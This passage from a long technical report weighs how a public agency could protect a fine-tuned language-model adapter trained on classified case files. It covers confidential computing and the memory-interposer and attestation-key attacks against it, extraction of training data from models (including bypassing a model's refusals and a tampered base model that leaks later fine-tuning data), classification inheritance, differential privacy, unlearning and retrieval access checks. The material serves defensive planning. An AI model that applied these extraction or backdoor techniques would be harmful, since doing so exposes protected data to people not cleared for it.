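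The real saving would be smaller, because the teams work the same office hours and will often need the pool at the same time. Moving GPUs between teams also means wiping them and reloading a model, which takes over a minute, and a case worker with a single question won't want to wait that long. One serving program for all 12 teams would avoid the wait and use fewer GPUs, but a flaw in that program could expose all 12 adapters.

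A sensible compromise is to separate departments by node and the agency's teams by whole GPU, and to allow partitions or time slicing only within a team. Teams could keep their serving GPUs during office hours and return them to the pool for training at night. The node would then need wiping twice a day instead of after every question.

Operators also object to the effect on people's work. Thiergart argues that compartmentalising information as strictly as US government insider programmes do would reduce productivity at AI companies too much to be practical. Her argument concerns frontier developers, whose engineers need to share ideas quickly. The agency's teams already aren't allowed to read one another's files, so separate projects would remove little access that they use. Requiring approved images and blocking internet access are more likely to slow them down.

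Thiergart also warns that a more complex system gives attackers more places to attack. The flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and OpenAI's package store are examples, as is a gateway flaw that Help Net Security describes, which turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. This risk favors allocating whole nodes, which need less software to keep tenants apart than partitions do. But whole nodes leave more GPUs idle, so operators have to trade some simplicity for better GPU use, or the reverse.

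## Encrypting weights while they are in use

The agency can encrypt its adapter in the registry and on the network, but the serving program has to decrypt it before a GPU can calculate with it at normal speed. The decrypted weights are then in memory, and on an ordinary server, whoever controls the host (the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read them there without breaking the encryption.

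Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host doesn't have. It also produces an attestation that lets a remote party check what is running before sending it secrets. RAND recommends confidential computing for protecting weights in use.

The agency has had little need to encrypt weights in use so far, because it owns its cluster. Suppose the cluster is now full, and the agency is considering renting GPUs from a cloud company whose staff mustn't read the adapter or the case files.

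### From an encrypted file to a running model

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs join a protected virtual machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains how to make key release depend on attestation. Together they give roughly six steps, each of which adds another party to trust.

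1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine from a disk image that the agency supplies. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and computes a hash of what it loads. The image itself is readable, so it can't contain the adapter or any passwords. The agency has to trust the processor's maker, which is Intel (whose version is called TDX) or AMD (SEV-SNP).
2. The GPU starts, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a secret key using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others are watching the connection. They encrypt the traffic between them from then on. The agency now has to trust NVIDIA too, and most of the relevant firmware is closed to outsiders.
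3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report. The processor's report contains the hash from the first step, its firmware version and whether protection is on. The signing keys derive from secrets built into the chips, so the agency is trusting that nobody has extracted them.
4. A key service compares both reports with a list of approved hardware, firmware and software. It should reject a GPU in NVIDIA's developer mode, which exposes performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is doing. The agency has to trust whoever runs this service, so it should run the service itself. ANSSI warns that a customer who uses the cloud company's key service is trusting the company, even if the customer supplied the keys.
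5. If everything matches, the service sends the adapter's decryption key over a connection tied to the signed report, so that only that virtual machine can read it. This relies on the same chip secrets as the third step. Anyone who can forge a report can collect the key here.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted adapter, decrypts it in protected memory and passes it to the GPU over the encrypted link. The agency now has to trust its own serving software and everyone who can log in to the virtual machine.

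After the last step, the weights are in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. A GPU needs readable data to compute, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of how the H100's protection works. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, instead describe the weights as encrypted there as well. At that point, hardware protects the weights by blocking the host's access. The memory also sits in the same package as the GPU's processors, and opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip.

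The virtual machine is the more likely weak point. It holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

### The agency on a rented server

The fourth step is difficult in practice. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud company let customers check every stage of a confidential virtual machine's start-up. The company usually supplies the first firmware that runs inside the machine, and customers often can't inspect or replace it. A dishonest administrator could use any unchecked stage to insert code that reads the adapter after the key arrives.

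The agency could avoid this by renting a whole physical server and installing its own virtual machine software. ANSSI considers that feasible, but only with expert engineering. An agency with one machine-learning engineer would have to hire help or accept the gap.

Even if all six steps work, the cloud company keeps a good deal of control.

| Item | What the cloud company can still see or do |
|---|---|
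| Adapter in storage | Copy the encrypted file, see its size, delete it or put back an older version |
| Base model | Read it, which doesn't matter because it is public |
| Disk image | Read it, or change it, though the key service should then refuse to release the key |
| Prompts and answers | See when they pass, how long they are and which addresses they come from |
| Running virtual machine | Stop it, slow it down, or send it unexpected signals in the hope of confusing it |
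| GPU | Switch it off, disconnect it or read basic information about its health |

The row on prompts is correct only if each user's encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine. If it ended at the company's own network equipment, as is common for websites, the company could read every case file that passed through. Either way, the agency would have to encrypt its logs before they left the machine.

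NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted, and its protected mode for several GPUs requires a customer to take all eight in a server. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic. The agency may not need to link Blackwell GPUs, because a single B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, enough to hold the 140 GB base model with about 42 GB left over. By NVIDIA's figure, the remaining memory is enough cache for only one user with a 128,000-token document. Storing the weights at 8 bits each would leave room for nearly three such users.

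### How much speed it costs

Published measurements of the performance overhead from encryption range from almost nothing to about 40%. Most of the difference comes from how often the CPU and GPU communicate and how well the serving software handles that communication.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on one rented H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also used one H100 but kept swapping whole models in and out of its memory. Asad and Grunseid ran the B200 tests, turning protection on and off on the same server. The table shows the drop in output or, for training rows, the increase in time per step.

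| Hardware and task | Model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, steady requests | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One H100, steady requests | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| One H100, swapping models | Several | 31% to 41% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, quantised | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
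| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training at 16 bits | 41 billion parameters | 13% |
| Eight B200s, training a mixture-of-experts model | About 43 billion parameters | 11% |

Wang and colleagues report larger throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by throughput with protection instead of normal throughput. The 31% to 41% range comes from a similar conversion of Martínez Ibarra and colleagues' finding that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection.

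Larger models don't necessarily lose more performance. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral-7B on the H100, and with protection on, it reached its maximum output at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. But the 72-billion-parameter model on the B200 lost far less than the 8-billion-parameter one because it ran on better software.

Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to two causes. The first is a delay of about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a command. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. In a simplified test, bundling all of a step's commands into one cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The second cause is that protection forces standard software to wait for each token to come back before it starts the next step, which accounts for the 34% to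 39% in the table. Asad and Grunseid's modified software moves the copying into the background.

The second cause is encryption between GPUs, which better software can't remove. It reduces the bandwidth of those links by 10% to 18%, so the total overhead depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. On eight GPUs, the overhead was 14% when answers were 256 tokens long and fell to low single digits at 2,048 tokens. The GPUs exchange the most data while the model processes the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. During training, the GPUs exchange data constantly, which is why the overhead there was 11% and 13%.

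Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they presumably benefit from reporting low overheads, though they also published many unflattering figures. NVIDIA also reports minimal overheads on Blackwell, and claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Vera Rubin systems run protected models at near-normal speed across a whole rack. The table includes no measurements of Vera Rubin.

The agency could probably run one B200 with the modified software at within a few percent of normal speed. The 6.5% worst case came from prompts of 4,096 tokens with answers of 1,024 tokens, and summarising case files also involves long prompts. With standard software, the agency should expect to lose a third of its capacity.

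Loading is much slower under protection. Data reached the B200 at between 3.5 and 10 GB a second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB a second normally. The 140 GB base model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The agency can keep the base model in memory and swap only the adapters, which would take about a tenth of a second each. If it had merged each team's adapter into a full model, its performance would be much closer to that in the table's swapping row.

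### Attacks on the memory modules

The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, which plug into slots in the server. In 2025, two research groups published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that put a small device called an interposer between a module and its slot. TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer memory and comes from the same group.

All three attacks exploited a weakness in how servers encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An observer can't decrypt it directly but can build a dictionary of which encrypted value stands for which data. Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext "unacceptable" on NVIDIA's link between processor and GPU, which avoids it by mixing a new number into every message.

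In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used repetition to steal a key. Software that signs a report processes the secret key a few bits at a time, fetching one entry from a small table for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry, then watched which ones the processor fetched to deduce the key's bits. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

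| Attack | Access needed | Affected processors | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on older DDR4 memory | Intel's third-generation Xeon | An attestation key for SGX, Intel's earlier technology |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Intel's third-generation Xeon, among others | Secrets in protected memory, by making several addresses lead to one location |
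| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on current DDR5 memory, and control of the host's operating system | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD's Zen 5 | Intel's attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| BadFuse (2026) | Software only | AMD's EPYC Milan | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

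With Intel's key, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. Without breaking the GPU's security, they presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and the checking software accepted it while the workload ran unprotected.

This is worse for the agency than a thief reading one server's memory. A key taken from any genuine processor can sign a false report, so an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and then ask the agency's key service for the adapter. The key service can prevent this by accepting only a list of processors that the agency knows to be in a secure data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that several operators have begun using such lists or checking machines' locations. The list won't help if the attackers are the data centre's technicians.

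Intel replied in its announcement on TEE.fail (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its technology. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said that it can't change the memory encryption with a software update. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. By contrast, two months before TEE.fail became public, NVIDIA's white paper listed among its goals that interposers on memory "cannot leak data or code", but that memory belongs to the processor and relies on Intel's or AMD's encryption.

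A fix would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older desktop chips varied the encryption on every write but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while servers need up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

The BadFuse attack works without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own code on AMD's security processor, a small separate chip inside the main one, then read the root secret from its permanent storage. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report claiming that a vulnerable machine was fully up to date. Milan processors date from 2021, so the agency could refuse them, but the attack shows that an intruder using only software can sometimes get what otherwise requires physically modifying the hardware.

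### Which attackers it stops

Confidential computing works best against people who have no physical access and are not very determined. It should stop a cloud administrator, or another customer who has escaped from their own virtual machine, from reading the agency's memory. It also makes theft much harder for a remote intruder with a stolen administrator account, who can copy ordinary memory in minutes but would need a working exploit against the processor to read the agency's protected memory.

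Encrypting weights in use doesn't reliably stop the cloud company, which has the servers, can open them and can afford a $1,000 attack. ANSSI says the technology isn't secure enough even against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to confuse protected machines or infer information from their timing. It advises customers who distrust a provider that much to use another one or their own hardware. The technology offers no protection against chip makers or governments able to coerce them.

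The agency should therefore rent only from a company it would largely trust with an unencrypted adapter, and treat encryption as extra protection against malicious employees and security lapses at that company. If the case files concern the cloud company or a government with power over it, the agency should wait for space on its own cluster. Encryption would be worthwhile there too, because it would limit what the cluster's administrators can read.

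### Computing without decrypting

Two cryptographic methods remove the need to trust the chip. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer, which only the key's owner can read. In secure multiparty computation, several servers each hold a random-looking share of every number. A weight of 7 might be split into 52 on one server and −45 on another. Each server can add its shares alone, but multiplying usually requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of times per token.

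Both methods remain far too slow for the agency. PUMA, a three-server system published in 2023, took around five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the agency's. At that rate, a 200-token summary would take about 17 hours. THOR, a 2024 system that uses homomorphic encryption, needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. The agency's base model is more than 600 times as large.

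Newer systems are probably faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with a method that slows the model by a few percent. Many homomorphic encryption designs also encrypt only the user's text and leave the weights unencrypted on the server. That would hide the case files from the cloud company but not the adapter. Multiparty computation can hide both, but the agency would need at least two cloud companies that it trusted not to conspire against it.

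For now these methods suit small models and calculations where a wait of minutes is acceptable.

### Permissions inside the protected machine

Encryption in use keeps out people who have no permission, but it doesn't restrict those who do. A training job with permission to read all 12 teams' folders can still read them inside a confidential virtual machine, and a case worker with a stolen password still gets answers. ANSSI likewise says that confidential computing "will do nothing" to protect weak passwords and badly written applications.

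Attestation doesn't help either, because it identifies the software but doesn't show whether the software should have so much access. If the agency had approved a serving program that could load every adapter, as Vertex AI's prediction account could in the ModeLeak test, the attestation report would correctly confirm that the approved program was running. It wouldn't show which user had asked for which adapter, so the program could still be a confused deputy.

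The agency can limit access by encrypting each of the 12 adapters with its own key. If they all shared one, a flaw in any team's virtual machine would expose every team's adapter. The key service can then give each machine only its own team's key, and refuse to renew it after the adapter is retired. A machine could keep a key it already has, so the agency would also have to shut the machine down and encrypt the next adapter with a new key.

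The key service needs its own rows in the permission table. Someone who can edit its list of approved software can add a program that prints out the weights, and the service will then send that program the key. Anyone who can change the list can therefore read every adapter, so two people should have to approve each change.

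## Whether a model inherits the classification of its training data

The agency can protect its adapter in storage, in transit and in use, but it still has to decide which staff may use it. Suppose it trained the adapter on 4,990 Secret documents and ten Top Secret ones. If the adapter counts as Top Secret, case workers with only a Secret clearance can't use it, even to summarise files they are allowed to read.

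*SEC301*, a Sandia National Laboratories course for staff with security clearances, explains the three US classification levels by how much disclosure could harm national security. Disclosure could cause damage if the information is Confidential, serious damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret.

The argument that a model inherits the level of its data goes roughly as follows.

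1. Training leaves traces of the data in the weights.
2. People with access to the model can recover some of that data.
3. Anything from which people can recover classified information must itself be classified.
4. The model's level is therefore at least the highest level in its training data.

### How much text the weights can hold

In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising it. They estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

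At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model could memorise about 31 GB. Llama 3's training data came to roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 TB of text, so its weights could hold only a tiny fraction of it word for word. The agency's adapter has 207 million parameters and could hold about 93 MB, while its 5,000 training documents of 700 words each come to only 20 MB. The researchers didn't test adapters, so this is a rough comparison, but the adapter doesn't seem too small to memorise everything it was trained on.

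Whether a model memorises a passage depends heavily on repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models produced a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it appeared ten times in the training data as if it appeared once. A model could still memorise a secret report that exists in one copy, because fine-tuning usually goes through a small dataset several times, and the same names and addresses recur throughout a team's case files.

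### What people have recovered

The highest recovery rates come from famous books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four commercial models from early 2025 to continue the opening of a book, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its refusals, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

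Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues had earlier studied open models in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). Because they had the weights, they could calculate the probability of any passage without waiting for the model to produce it. Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the agency's base model, had memorised much of the same novel, but the models they tested had memorised far less of most books. Harry Potter is widely copied and quoted online, so these results don't reliably indicate how much of an obscure case file a model would retain.

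Experiments on fine-tuned models are closer to the agency's situation. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dishonest developer could train an open model to reveal the private data that somebody else later fine-tuned it on. By querying the fine-tuned model, the developer could recover up to 76.3% of 5,000 private prompts, or 94.9% under more favourable conditions. The attack would work against the agency only if the developer of its base model had trained it this way, and a valid signature wouldn't reveal that.

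Membership inference is a weaker kind of recovery, in which the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the model trained on it. That fact can itself be secret, for example if the document is a letter from an informant. Researchers often measure success by the chance that an attack rates a random training document as more likely to be training data than a random outside one. Guessing would score 50%. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports less than 70% in realistic settings for models trained from scratch. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-Tuned Large Language Models via Self-Prompt Calibration* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 90% for fine-tuned models.

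| Experiment | Model and data | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; a novel with many copies online | Queries | 95.8% of the book |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4.1; the same novel | Queries | 4.0% of the book |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters; 5,000 private examples | Queries, after tampering with the base model | Up to 76.3% of the prompts |
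| Hayes and colleagues | Models of up to 1 billion parameters; web text | Token probabilities, and enough computing to train comparison models | Membership, less than 70% |
| Fu and colleagues | Fine-tuned models; small datasets | Token probabilities | Membership, about 90% |

There is strong evidence that models retain some training data and that people can extract it. This doesn't show that any particular secret is recoverable from any particular model. But a low average recovery rate wouldn't help the agency much if the one passage extracted came from a Top Secret document. The agency also has to assume a more capable attacker when it labels the weight files than when it labels the serving endpoint, because a thief can query a stolen copy without limits.

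### The rule for documents made from other documents

Classification rules already cover new material made from classified information. ClearanceJobs, a careers and news site for people with clearances, quotes the National Archives' definition of derivative classification, which includes "paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form information that is already classified". Whoever does this must mark the new material to match its sources. In one of the site's examples, an employee writes a one-page summary of four documents and takes only a few sentences from a Top Secret section. The whole page becomes Top Secret unless security officials decide otherwise.

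An adapter trained on ten Top Secret documents and 4,990 Secret ones looks very much like that summary. Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classification, also defines information to include documentary material in any physical form, so it doesn't matter that weights are numbers rather than words.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the rule applies to the information rather than the document it came from. If the employee had used only the unclassified paragraphs of a Top Secret report, her summary would be unclassified. Similarly, if training on the ten documents taught the adapter only to write shorter sentences, it would contain none of their secrets, and the rule would give no reason to mark it Top Secret.

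Whether material must carry a secret's label depends on whether the people who might obtain it could feasibly recover the secret. Governments send encrypted classified messages over public networks because nobody can realistically read them without the key. Model weights offer no comparable protection, since prompting the model with the first line of a training document may be enough to recover the rest.

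Nobody can check an adapter the way they check a summary. At Sandia, trained staff called derivative classifiers decide what level a document needs, and each may review only material in their own area of expertise. A classifier could read a one-page summary and find no Top Secret facts in it, but she can't do that with an adapter's 207 million numbers, and the adapter could answer questions about the work of all 12 case teams. Inheritance is therefore best understood as a presumption that the model takes the highest level of its data until somebody has good evidence for a lower one.

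This makes the model's label very sensitive to mistakes in the documents' labels. If each of 5,000 Secret documents had a 0.1% chance of being marked Top Secret by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 99.3%, and one would be enough to raise the whole adapter's label to Top Secret. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that mistakes are common. A US government notice in August described high error rates and frequent over-classification. Under-classification is more dangerous here, because a Top Secret document marked Secret could give the adapter a label that is too low.

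### When the whole ranks above its parts

A model may need a higher classification than any item in its training data. Under Executive Order 13526, a collection of unclassified items can be classified if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. A delivery schedule, a staff rota and a fuel order might each be harmless, but together they could reveal the date of an operation. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher quoted by Lawrence, warns that adversaries can combine declassified documents in this way.

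A post on Canisius University's generative AI blog argues that a language model makes the problem much worse, because it can connect sources in ways that no human has considered. The author gave ChatGPT descriptions of two imaginary creatures, one of which barks, and it inferred that the other might dislike the barking, which neither description mentioned. He concludes that nobody can guarantee that a model's answers will stay at the classification level of its sources, since nobody can list all the possible answers. He considers having a Top Secret model check a Secret model's answers, but a warning would confirm that the Secret model had produced Top Secret information. Staff would then have to take the Secret model offline and wipe the machine.

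The toy example shows that a model can combine two documents it is given, but not that training on thousands of them makes it discover military secrets. An analyst cleared to read the same documents can also combine them, and nobody raises her library's classification because of what she might work out. The compilation rule concerns what a collection reveals, so raising every model's classification by one level as a precaution seems excessive.

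A more practical approach is to list the conclusions that would be classified at a higher level, then question the model about them before release. For the agency, these might include the identity of an informant whom no single file names. If the model gets any of them right more often than someone guessing from public facts would, it needs a higher label. If it gets them all wrong, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't need one, because a different prompt might have produced a correct answer.

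### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only widely used method that gives a mathematical limit on what a model reveals about its training data. During training, the software limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise. The limit works by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

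P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

A small ε means the record has little effect on which model training produces. The second number, δ, allows for a very small probability that this limit fails.

Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0 and an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the agency trained on a particular letter, or odds of 1 to 99. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e, about 2.72, which would raise the probability to about 2.7%. The attacker therefore learns very little, even with a full copy of the weights and unlimited computing power.

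But the guarantee covers one record at a time. If an informant appears in ten of the agency's records, the limit for all ten together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The same attacker's confidence could then rise from 1% to as much as 99.6%. An actual attack might achieve far less, but the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, which suits personal privacy better than classified information. It can hide whether a hospital used a particular patient's record. But a classification label protects a fact, and 500 reports may mention the same fact. A model can learn it from all of them together without exceeding the limit for any one report. To protect the fact, the agency would have to treat all 500 reports as a single record, which would require much more noise.

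Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) measured a version of this problem in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, health care text and emails. Sentence-level differential privacy reduced the leaks, but the models still leaked about 3% of the personal details, such as names.

The noise also makes models worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with training text, but judged that the model performed about as well as models trained without the noise five years earlier. At an ε of 2, ignoring the very small δ, the attacker's 1% could rise to 6.9%.

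Differential privacy could support a lower classification label for the model if each secret appeared in only one record and the privacy parameter ε were small. However, most secrets in the agency's case files probably appear in several records.

### Removing data before or after training

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Deduplication takes little effort, but those models still produced some memorised text. It also removes only repeated wording, so ten reports that describe the same meeting in different words would all remain.

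Redaction removes the sensitive parts of each document. It can fail if the context reveals what was removed, for example when a report blanks out an official's name but leaves her job title. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing some people's details can also lead a model to memorise other people's instead. The agency would therefore need to test the model again after training it on the redacted documents, to check whether it has memorised the details that stayed in.

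Leaving out the ten Top Secret documents is simpler and much more convincing, because a model can't memorise a document it wasn't trained on. If the other 4,990 really are Secret and don't repeat the same facts, the adapter gets a Secret label under the presumption. The agency would lose 0.2% of its training data and keep the adapter available to most of its staff.

Unlearning tries to remove information after training, usually by training the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers. That often hides the information without erasing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that, across several common unlearning methods, models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Reducing the weights to 4 bits raised the figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding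 undid the change. A thief who compressed the agency's model to copy it faster might therefore restore the secrets by accident.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to recover removed information by retraining the model on some of the removed facts, which they assumed an attacker already knew. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy on other removed facts.

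Retraining from scratch without the unwanted documents is the only sure way to keep them out of the new model, and it's practical for an adapter. However, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with both the old and new versions can compare them to extract the removed data more easily than from the old version alone. The agency would therefore have to delete the old adapter from its registry, checkpoints and backups, and assume that anyone who had already copied it still had the data.

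None of the unlearning results would justify a lower label for a model that somebody might copy. The results might justify continuing to run the model at its existing label, behind a serving endpoint, for a few days while a replacement trains.

### Looking documents up instead

The agency could also keep case files out of the weights by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the files for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model answers from those passages, and its weights don't change.

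*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how companies build such systems for US intelligence agencies. An analyst who works on Iraq can search only a library of documents for that work. If she asks about spies in China, she gets no useful answer, because her library has no documents about them and the model was never trained on any. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, says "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant is trained on all the agency's files. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for these libraries, so he has a commercial interest in retrieval, but his objection to training follows from the evidence on memorisation.

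| Question | Adapter trained on the files | Retrieval with an access check |
|---|---|---|
| Who can learn from a document? | Potentially everyone who can query the adapter | Only users who may read that document |
| What happens when someone changes teams? | They lose the whole adapter or keep all of it | Their next search leaves out the old team's files |
| How does the agency withdraw a document? | By retraining, then deleting old versions | By deleting it from the library |
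| What label does an answer need? | The adapter's, as nobody knows which documents shaped it | Usually the highest among the passages used |
| What happens when a better base model appears? | The agency trains again | The agency keeps the same library |

The row on labels may be the most useful one for a classification officer. Retrieval records which passages went into each answer, so she can apply the rule for summaries much as she would to a summary written by a person. She would still have to check for answers that reveal more than any of their passages does alone.

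Security then depends on the access check. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns of security incidents if a system searches documents at several classification levels without enforcing their restrictions. The search software has to exclude forbidden passages before the model sees them. Telling the model not to mention them isn't an access check, because a user may be able to get the model to ignore that instruction. Search software that can read the whole library could also become a confused deputy, so it should search with the user's own permissions.

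The library is sensitive too, because it usually stores an embedding of each passage. In *Text Embeddings Reveal Almost As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. The agency should therefore give the embeddings the same label as the documents. The passages also pass through the key-value cache and perhaps the logs, so the GPUs still need the same protection as the case files.

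Retrieval is worse at tasks that depend on many documents at once. A 128,000-token prompt fits about 130 of the agency's 5,000 documents, so the model can't detect a pattern spread across all of them unless the search happens to find the right ones. Retrieval also doesn't teach the model a skill, such as laying out summaries the way the agency prefers.

The agency can recover some of that by training an adapter on invented case files or published court rulings, then using retrieval for the real ones. This is probably the better design for summarising and cross-checking files. Training on the real files would be justified mainly if the agency needed the model to learn from them as a whole and everyone who used the model had clearance for all of them.

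### What the US government has decided

The US government hasn't published a rule on how to label trained weights. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, issued guidance on AI in March (ISOO, 2026). ISOO confirmed that the existing rules on classified information apply to AI systems, and it prohibited staff from entering classified information into any system connected to the internet, to equipment outside the agency's control, or to an environment not approved for such information. It told agencies to consult their own security and technology staff on everything else, and it didn't address whether a model inherits the classification of its training data.

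The Defense Department's guide to AI security, DoD (2025), doesn't address differences in classification, except to tell staff to follow existing policy for the most restricted intelligence. It recommends that system owners review an AI system's outputs, at least each time they renew its approval, to decide whether it needs a different security category. Reviewing outputs is a reasonable way to find out that a label is too low, but, as with backdoors, it can't show that a model holds nothing more sensitive than what the reviewers saw.

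The department, now called the Department of War, has been pushing for wider use of its data. In a January 2026 strategy, it authorised its chief AI office to order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines (Department of War, 2026). Anyone who refuses a request from that office must justify the refusal within seven days. Under the strategy, new commercial models should also reach staff within 30 days of public release. If the department trained its own variants on classified data, it might have to retrain them nearly every month to keep up.

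In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let commercial developers train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report sourced to an unnamed defence official. Developers would train a copy of a model in an approved data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. Previously, these companies' models could read classified documents but were not trained on them.

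Training a model in an approved data centre protects the documents during that stage, but it doesn't determine who may query the finished model. That group could be much larger than the group cleared for every document the model was trained on.

Official announcements since then have been about using models, not training them. In May the department reached agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the networks include ones for Secret data and for the most highly classified systems. A company can install an ordinary commercial model on such a network without putting any secrets into the model's weights.

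Agencies will find it harder to avoid the question of how to label models if they start sharing them with one another. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to start exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several separate secure networks. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may contain rules on labelling, but the public text has none. An official who wants to share a variant trained on Secret reports through such an exchange will have to label it, and the safest presumption is that it inherits the highest classification of its training data.

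## Matching the levels of data, models and compute

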